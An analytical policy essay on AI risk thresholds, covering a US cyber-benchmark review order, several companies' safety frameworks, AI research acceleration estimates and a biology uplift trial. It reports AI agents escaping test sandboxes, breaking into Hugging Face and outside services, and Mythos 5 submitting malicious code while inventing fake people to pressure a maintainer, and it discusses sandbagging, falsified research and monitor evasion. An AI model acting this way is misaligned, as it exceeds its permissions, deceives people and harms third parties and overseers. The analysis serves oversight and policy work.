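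The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has separate testing agreements with developers. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), announced expanded agreements in May. They cover national security risks in general, and developers often supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed. But according to press accounts summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order.

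### What the trigger catches

A benchmark of hacking ability avoids most of the problems of counting operations. It should detect a model's skill regardless of how the model acquired it, provided the testers supply good tools and enough inference compute. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats this kind of measurement as a sounder basis for review than the one in President Biden's 2023 order.

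The leaked terms lose part of that advantage. A small model that is excellent at breaking into industrial control systems but mediocre at everything else may not count as state of the art. The framework also does not cover open-weight models. This fits the administration's wish for American open models to spread around the world, as described in Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). But it leaves a large gap in protection against misuse, because no company can close the account of someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

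The exclusion also leaves out most of the strongest Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), sees a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. A voluntary American programme could hardly make a Chinese company submit a model before release, but the NSA could still test the model once it was available to download and warn defenders about what it can do.

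For closed models, review before release suits misuse well, because defenders can use the interval to find and patch flaws, but it suits loss of control poorly. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. Within days, agents running partly on GPT-5.6 Sol had broken into Hugging Face. The model chiefly responsible was unreleased, so a review tied to release would not have covered it.

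One leaked term might restrict internal use. Axios reported that during the 30 days, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. It could also mean the officials who handle the government's copy, since the order calls for protection against insider risk when the government gets access. Even on Nolan's reading, the restriction would start only when the model was nearly ready for release.

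The order does not mention biological weapons or a model's own conduct. Its section on crime concerns people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

### Whether hacking skill can stand in for both risks

The best argument for a single capability trigger is that misuse and loss of control often require the same skills. A criminal who wants to steal from a bank's servers needs a model that can find a flaw, write code to exploit it and move through the network. A model needs much the same skills to break out of a test without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or to steal credentials and copy itself to other machines. A model without these skills is unlikely to do serious damage through computers, whether it is following instructions or acting on its own. A regulator could therefore run one test for both risks without predicting who would start an attack. Some remedies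 also address both risks, such as patching a server, which makes it harder for either a gang or an agent acting without instructions to enter.

Other incidents from the summer fit this argument. Nolan describes a cybersecurity test in which a contractor's setup error gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access. The model then found a flaw in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes. It needed hacking skills to do this, but it did not have to escape from anything.

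Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute are harder to fit. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity evaluations in July, for which it had deliberately provided internet access and switched off some safeguards. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. If the two models were about equally capable, the difference must have come largely from something other than skill, such as propensity. The numbers are weak evidence, since the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and Fortune judged Sol slightly less capable than Mythos 5. Still, testing both models on a hacking benchmark would not have shown which one needed closer monitoring.

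Some of the conduct was also closer to fraud than to hacking. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. A benchmark that covers only software flaws would not measure this kind of skill, and outsiders do not know whether the NSA's benchmark does.

A cyber threshold fails more clearly for biological advice, because a model could guide someone through growing a pathogen even if it was bad at hacking. The most advanced general models tend to be strong at both, so the threshold would probably catch many dangerous biological advisers by accident. But the review that followed would do little about them. Thirty days is long enough to fix a lot of software, but hospitals have no equivalent fix for a new virus. The phrase "national security risks" in the leaked definition may be broad enough to cover biology, but the order directs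 the agencies to build a benchmark only for cyber capabilities.

A trigger based on a hacking benchmark can also miss deception. A model assigned to safety research could falsify the results without hacking anything, because it already has permission to edit the files. To catch this, developers would need to compare what the model reported with what it did, which the benchmark doesn't measure. A deceptive model might also do badly on the benchmark on purpose, and then the trigger would fail for misuse as well.

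The argument for a shared trigger is therefore strongest for break-ins. A high score there might justify both vetting customers and limiting an in-house agent's credentials, but the order provides for neither.

### A threshold that outsiders cannot check

Keeping a hacking benchmark secret has advantages. If developers knew the tasks, the answers could get into their training data, deliberately or by accident, and scores would mean less. A developer could also train a model to score just below a published threshold. Some tasks might be dangerous to publish, since a realistic test of whether a model can disable a power grid may partly explain how to do it. The NSA can also use intelligence on foreign hackers that a civilian tester might never see.

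These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but weaker reasons to hide everything else. The Next Web reported that the benchmark and the threshold are classified but the framework is not. The White House chose not to publish the framework.

The secrecy also puts new companies at a disadvantage. A company that submits five models and learns the result for each can start to work out the threshold, while a start-up submitting its first model has no earlier results to learn from. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

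A classified threshold is also harder to plan for than a compute threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether they meet the classified threshold, and that the criteria will not go through the usual public comment. Koopman's complaint that companies can't contest the result matters more if the label can lead to restrictions like those of June.

The public has less information than the companies do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA may also get early access to any model it labels, which gives it a reason to set the threshold low, and outsiders could not tell if it did. "We want access to all the models," Kosiba said in August, and Defense One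 cites reporting that the agency already uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks.

The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Their staff can work with classified material, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. These checks would catch some errors without revealing the tests, but they would take more time and staff. The Atlantic Council article proposes keeping some technical details classified but publishing the criteria that expose a company to restrictions, including the capabilities that trigger a review, and how to appeal. That division seems sensible for hacking. A published rule could refer to taking over a well-defended company network without human help, and the NSA could keep its test network secret.

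Secrecy would be harder to defend if the government extended the benchmark to loss of control. The NSA knows a great deal about attackers but has no obvious advantage in judging how a model behaves inside the company that trained it. Researchers are still working out how to measure that behavior, so they would need to see the method to find its faults. The Institute for Law and AI reported that, after the summer's incidents, its own Mackenzie Arnold called for other evidence through mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate serious cases and a better view of internal use of models, none of which the order includes.

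## Company safety frameworks with a threshold for each risk

The June order uses a single ability, hacking, to select the models the government wants to see. The developers of those models use several thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Because California's law and the EU's Code of Practice mostly let developers choose their thresholds, these frameworks contain most of the action triggers that apply to frontier models today.

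### Five frameworks side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* replaced the February 2025 version. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and revised it heavily in April 2025. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, a month after xAI published its risk management framework.

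| Company and version | Misuse thresholds | Thresholds for AI research, autonomy or misalignment | What a crossing sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons; standing in for scarce experts in developing new ones | AI systems with the access and ability to commit serious sabotage; automated research that doubles the pace of AI progress | Weapons: filters, access controls and security for the weights. Sabotage: a written account of risk. Automated research: logging, behaviour tests and outside review. Delay only in two scenarios that depend on rivals |
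| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, and for hacking | "High" and "Critical" levels for AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One level each for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation | Two levels for AI research; two exploratory levels for reasoning that could undermine human control | Security for the weights and a written safety case before release; for AI research, also before large-scale internal use |
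| Meta, version 2 | Three outcomes for hacking and three for chemical and biological weapons | Loss of the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, or to monitor it in operation | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards before further development |
| xAI, August 2025 | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | The model must be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK | Deployment only within the limits |

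xAI's framework is the only one of the five that gave a simple number for each risk. MASK compares what a model asserts under pressure with what it answers when nobody is pushing it. An outsider could check both limits with a few days of testing, which is more than the other frameworks offer. The limits themselves are loose, though. If a model answers 4% of restricted questions, someone who asks 30 different ones has about a 70% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the chances are independent. A model that lied in 49% of cases would also pass, and lying under pressure is only one of the tendencies that could lead to loss of control.

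### Anthropic's four thresholds

Both of Anthropic's weapons thresholds concern uplift. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs can use it to design a new agent without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists they would otherwise need. The resulting weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

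Anthropic already applies the safeguards for the lower threshold, which include classifiers (programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones) and rewards for people who find ways around them. Although the threshold worked as designed, the classifiers it triggered were flawed. In August 2026 the company disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in them for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the 186-page document on the blog ai.rud.is.

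The sabotage threshold works differently because it depends on a model's job as well as its ability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately good at pursuing goals on their own and at subterfuge. A model could therefore cross it without retraining if the company gives it more work and more access. This addresses the problem of a model that passes its tests and later gets an administrator's account.

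Propensity matters only after a model crosses this threshold. Anthropic recommends that the developer then make a strong argument that its systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. At first the developer may be able to argue that the model isn't capable of such sabotage. Later it will probably need evidence about monitoring, restricted access and the model's propensity. The July break-in at Hugging Face would fall well short of that level of harm.

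Crossing the sabotage threshold also commits Anthropic to less than crossing a weapons threshold, for which the company promises specific protections. For sabotage, it promises to publish a report every three to six months on its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to meet its own recommendation but does not guarantee that it will, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

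The threshold for automated research covers both misuse and loss of control, and calls for separate arguments about each. Anthropic reasons that AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats arrive very quickly. Once a developer reaches this threshold, the policy recommends that it show three things: that outside users, even those backed by leading states, can't use its models to cause a catastrophe; that malicious employees can't either, up to and including the chief executive; and that the models themselves don't have dangerous goals.

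None of the four thresholds covers hacking, although Anthropic's own Mythos prompted the federal review of cyber-capable models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the omission odd. He understood the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough by itself, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with it in practice. The dispute over Fable 5 showed that the company does have safeguards against hacking, but it has not published a threshold for them.

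### Meta's common scale

Meta's first framework covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons. The second adds loss of control and rates every risk on the same scale. A model is "high" risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to any of Meta's threat scenarios. It is "critical" if continued development could do so, or if deployment would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk. Meta assigns the rating before it adds safeguards, and the safeguards must bring the risk down to "moderate" or lower.

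Meta describes the risks separately but attaches the same consequences to them. For misuse, it lists harms, such as a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. For loss of control, it lists two failures of oversight, which count even if no harm has occurred. In one, people can no longer judge a model's safety before deployment, perhaps because research is moving faster than testing or because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the other, people can no longer monitor the model in operation because it disables the monitors or learns to evade them.

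Meta explains that many paths to catastrophe pass through the same few failures, while the resulting harms are hard to foresee. A legislature could base an incident trigger on those failures, which would avoid California's requirement that somebody be hurt first. But Meta's list is short. Meta defines loss of control to include losing the ability to contain or shut down a system, yet it lists neither as a separate outcome. Containment failed at OpenAI in July. Meta leaves other scenarios for further research.

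A third element of the framework fits misuse much better than loss of control. Meta includes only outcomes that are "net new", meaning that nobody could bring them about at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI. This requirement can exclude a bioweapon that people could make without AI, much as California excludes information that people can find elsewhere. But it doesn't exclude any loss-of-control outcomes, because none of them could happen without AI.

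Meta also states in the framework that it expects catastrophic misuse to come mostly through hostile use of models it has deployed, but considers loss of control about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including internal. Elsewhere, Meta counts internal use as a form of deployment. If "deployment" has that meaning in the rating table, a high-risk model needs its safeguards before Meta's own staff can use it widely, which would be stricter than OpenAI's rule.

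### How Astra reached the critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), a model is at this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on difficult targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High".

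OpenAI became sure only later, when its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that the model met the threshold, the first model to do so. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that, in expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them.

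In August, OpenAI nonetheless paused some internal work on Astra, isolated the model's test environments, and restricted its access to networks and tools. It also stored the weights more securely and began monitoring every run in which Astra worked as an agent. OpenAI required any Astra work without these controls to stop.

Most of these measures guard against the model itself. Protecting the weights keeps out thieves, but isolating a test network does little to stop a criminal customer, and Astra had no customers yet. A threshold for hacking ability, which most people would classify as a misuse risk, had triggered safeguards against loss of control. The definition allows this because it describes what the model can do without specifying who wants it done. This is good evidence that misuse and loss of control can share a trigger when the danger is hacking.

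Misuse and loss of control might share a measure of hacking ability, but loss of control needed a lower threshold. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a "High" model needs safeguards before release, and only a "Critical" one needs them during development. That order makes sense for misuse, but OpenAI's models started escaping their test environments before they reached "Critical". Constantin counts at least three escapes by OpenAI's agents in the three weeks before the August announcement, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in, was rated only "High".

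On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, which it thought no longer suited the systems it was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new monitoring system that checks the model's internal activity at every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, and it adds about 20% to the computing cost. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not monitored the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule that depends on a developer's own estimate of a model's ability will fail in the same way when that estimate is too low.

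The framework also had no threshold for one of Astra's more worrying properties, a decline in how well people can monitor its reasoning. According to InfoQ, the decline was substantial and is described in the same document that reports the "Critical" rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers alignment and monitoring in long sections separate from the one on the framework's thresholds. A decline in monitoring matters a great deal for loss of control and much less for misuse. Under Meta's framework, a large enough decline could itself count as crossing a threshold.

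### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. To judge acceleration, the company looks for a doubling of the pace, which it defines as two years' worth of normal progress in one year.

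In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much compute and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, which together are worth 3 × 3 = 9 times as much compute. Two normal years are worth 9 × 9 = 81 times as much, so a developer has doubled its pace if it achieves an 81-fold gain in one year. At 1.9 times the normal pace, the gain would be about 65-fold, and at 1.4 times, about 22-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity is different and usually easier, because twice the input rarely gives twice the progress.

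Anthropic must compare the pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend will lead to still faster progress. In July the company added that the threshold does not cover a steady or slowing pace, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The threshold is meant to detect AI systems improving AI systems in an accelerating loop.

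That exclusion is sensible for a measure of acceleration, but it omits a loss-of-control risk. If AI agents did 90% of a company's research while a chip shortage held progress to its old pace, they would have just as many chances to tamper with the next model as if progress had sped up. Anthropic would have to rely on its sabotage threshold to cover that risk.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR used numbers from the private report to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the leading indicators.

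METR then spent 11 weeks looking into the question at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain it.

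The estimate rests mostly on an index that combines many test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result as 1.9 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. A threshold of exactly 2 lies within both ranges. The evidence for a large acceleration is quite good, but it can't show whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold.

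Outsiders can't settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This problem is hard to avoid with this kind of threshold, because the evidence that a company's research is speeding up may be what its rivals want. By contrast, a company can publish how often novices succeeded in a biology trial without publishing the instructions.

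METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic describes as an early warning. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical, concluding that the report's February edition did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

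On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

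The policy allows Anthropic to act on a forecast because it covers a doubling of research speed that the company will "observe or expect". This helps with loss of control, since a company that waits for proof may not get it until a model is already doing much of its research. Compute thresholds have the same advantage, but a regulator can check a forecast of compute against chip orders, while a forecast of research speed is mostly the company's judgement.

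### What the crossing required

Anthropic's plan for automated research includes ambitious security projects, detailed logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. The company had started some of this long before November. It launched the security projects by April. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on October 6 it met its goal for attacking its own safeguards, having built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters and compared the results with those of outsiders in its rewards programme.

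Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its policy promises a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until its own safety is at least as good. Neither situation seems to apply, because several companies are close together and there is no agreement on safety.

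Both promises depend only on the research threshold. If a model could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen but was no use for AI research, the policy would call for stronger protections but would not commit the company to delaying the model until those protections were ready.

Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November, as reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes a law with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement by AI systems.

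A pause on general release, like the federal review before release, mainly protects against misuse. The pause alone does not stop Anthropic's own agents from using a new model to build the next one, which is the activity the threshold measures. A speed limit would address that activity directly, but it would need a reliable measure of speed, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 suggests nobody has one yet.

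### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a score, quotations and reasons for each company on every criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 51%.

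| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and their monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

Stelling and colleagues describe safeguards against loss of control as "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically describe open research questions where their frameworks should list measures. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, proposes automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning at the first of its exploratory levels, but treats what to do once that monitoring stops working as a subject for research. In the same study, most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

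The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with good practices and a vague document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and Meta's second version, so Meta's new section on loss of control did not affect Meta's score. The study's finding on safeguards still fits what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI had a threshold for hacking and a list of safeguards for it, but no working monitor on the model that escaped.

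If safeguards against loss of control are this weak, a separate threshold may achieve less than it appears to. Companies know roughly which safeguards to install when a model crosses a biological threshold, but when one crosses a sabotage threshold they may have little more to offer than a report and a research programme. This is a reason to develop better safeguards and, until they exist, to have the threshold trigger limits on what the model is allowed to do inside the company.

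### Whether the categories follow the risks

The companies divide their thresholds differently, so the risks themselves probably don't dictate the division. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI research that covers both misuse and loss of control, while Meta treats AI research as one route to losing control. OpenAI's most consequential threshold is for hacking, which has no threshold at Anthropic. Google DeepMind lists harmful manipulation, which neither Anthropic nor Meta includes. Some of these differences must reflect which teams each company has and which tests those teams already know how to run.

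The companies agree more about evidence and safeguards. Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind all treat loss of control as a risk that can arise from internal use. Weapons thresholds in these frameworks concern how much a model helps people, and the safeguards are filters, vetting and protection of the weights. Thresholds for sabotage or lost oversight concern access and concealment, and the safeguards are restrictions on the model and monitoring of its work. This division is unlikely to be just a product of how the companies are organised, because competitors that disagree on much else arrived at it separately or at least chose to keep it.

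Experience has also pushed companies towards separate thresholds. In a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic wrote that its safety policy had so far come into force mainly because of human misuse, and that it had separate commitments on misalignment for future models. By August 2026 the company had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

### When companies rewrite their own thresholds

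According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it will not promise to follow alone.

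Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the forefront. Anthropic admitted this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and in November it did so.

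This argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival already sells a model that gives the same help with a weapon, a criminal can use that model instead, so Anthropic's restraint prevents little. But a rival's carelessness does not make Anthropic's own agents safer. If those agents sabotage the training of their successors, Anthropic could have avoided that harm by slowing down. The company can reply that the world is more likely to lose control of advanced AI if only careless developers have it. That may be right, but it depends on a prediction about other companies, whereas Anthropic can directly examine and limit the danger from its own agents.

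Other companies have loosened their wording too. Meta's first framework required the company to stop developing a critical-risk model and not to release a high-risk one. The second allows it to develop or deploy such models with mitigations. The practical difference may be small, because Meta can still proceed only if the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Stelling and colleagues found several cases where commitments weakened without a clear reason, and warned that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

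Some thresholds plainly need rewriting. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 the company decided that these abilities did not justify the next level of safeguards, so it made the threshold a prompt for further testing instead. It also added a threshold for AI research, which it split in two in March 2025 and replaced in February 2026. It clarified or revised the replacement in April and July. Shortly before the February change, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached the old threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it liked. The substance of the lower weapons threshold has changed much less. A law that had adopted Anthropic's loss-of-control threshold in 2024 would now contain a threshold that the company has abandoned.

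The company that rewrites a threshold is the same one the old threshold would have restrained. Anthropic does publish each change with a list of differences, and its board must approve the change after consulting a trust set up to look after the company's mission, but neither step gives an outsider a veto. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Anthropic also keeps the documents it uses to comply with that law separate from its scaling policy, so the state may not be able to enforce a promise made in the policy.

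## Evidence that a threshold has been crossed

Someone has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, however carefully a company or legislature words it. To assess misuse, researchers can give a model to some people, withhold it from others and compare how the two groups do. Loss of control is difficult to test for because researchers need to know how a model behaves when nobody is checking, and testing is itself a form of checking.

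### Acting without proof on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, without knowing whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. That threshold was an earlier version of the lower weapons threshold in the company's current policy, but it covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. Anthropic said a model would reach it if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education.

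The evidence was indirect. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, on some proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of weapons work. Anthropic "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model gave novices uplift, though the results did not show that a novice could make a weapon with its help.

Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had made that determination for Sonnet 3.7 but not for Opus 4 by the time Opus 4 launched, so the policy required the safeguards for Opus 4. Anthropic did rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection.

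Applying the new safeguards unnecessarily would have had fairly minor drawbacks. They included classifiers that blocked a narrow range of weapons-related conversations, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. The classifiers used a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic could remove the protections later if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

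### The 2025 uplift trial

The best direct evidence on uplift came from a trial that began the following month, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models.

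The participants worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not the method or the materials. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by two and a half (ratio of success rates 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a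 doubling from 6.6%.

Other measures gave some sign of uplift. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When they pooled all the tasks in an analysis designed after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models helped least with assembling DNA, for which they often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

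One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A regulator relying on test scores alone would probably have expected novices with such a model to do far better in the trial than they did.

The trial covered one workflow and only novices, and the threshold's phrase "significantly assist" has no number attached, so the result doesn't establish that Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 was a false alarm. The bigger problem with waiting for trials is timing. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, nine months after Opus 4 launched, when developers had already moved on to newer models. By September, Anthropic had judged that its latest model reached the lower weapons threshold but, "with some uncertainty", fell short of the higher one, according to its *System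 Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### From uplift to expected attacks

A trial can supply only one part of the expected-harm formula described earlier, which is how much a model changes a person's chance of success. Suppose 20 people a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and a model raises each person's chance of success from 1% to 3%.

Without the model: 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 expected successes a year

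With the model: 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 expected successes a year

The expected number of successes rises from one every five years to one every 20 months, and the chance of at least one in a given year rises from 18% to 46%. A tripling is slightly above the top of the trial's confidence interval, so it is a pessimistic assumption for novices using mid-2025 models. The trial is of little use for judging later models or attackers with more training.

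The answer depends just as heavily on the number of attackers, which no trial measures. With two attackers a year instead of 20, the model raises the expected number of successful attacks a year from 0.02 to 0.06, or one every 17 years. With 200 attackers, it raises the number from two to six. Successful biological attacks do not happen twice a year, so history seems to rule out 200 attackers, but it can hardly distinguish two from ten.

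The attackers' skills matter too. Two trained microbiologists whose chances of success rise from 10% to 30% add as much expected harm as the 20 novices. A trial that found no uplift among undergraduates could still miss the harm added by the microbiologists.

### What UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 found

Researchers usually test propensity in simulations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, imitates the conditions inside an AI company to see whether a model will sabotage the safety research it is helping with. In July 2026, AISI accidentally got real-world evidence of propensity during the hacking test described earlier.

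The 19 unauthorised actions came from 10 of the test's 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

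These rates don't transfer easily to other settings. UK AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that a faulty prompt in some runs made the task look impossible by permitted means, and that the instructions did not tell the models to leave outsiders alone. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. But faulty prompts can't fully explain the behavior, because the model sometimes behaved this way when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

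AISI followed this up with experiments in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used the record of the worst run to resume it from just before the attack, with a simulator standing in for the internet. They first edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

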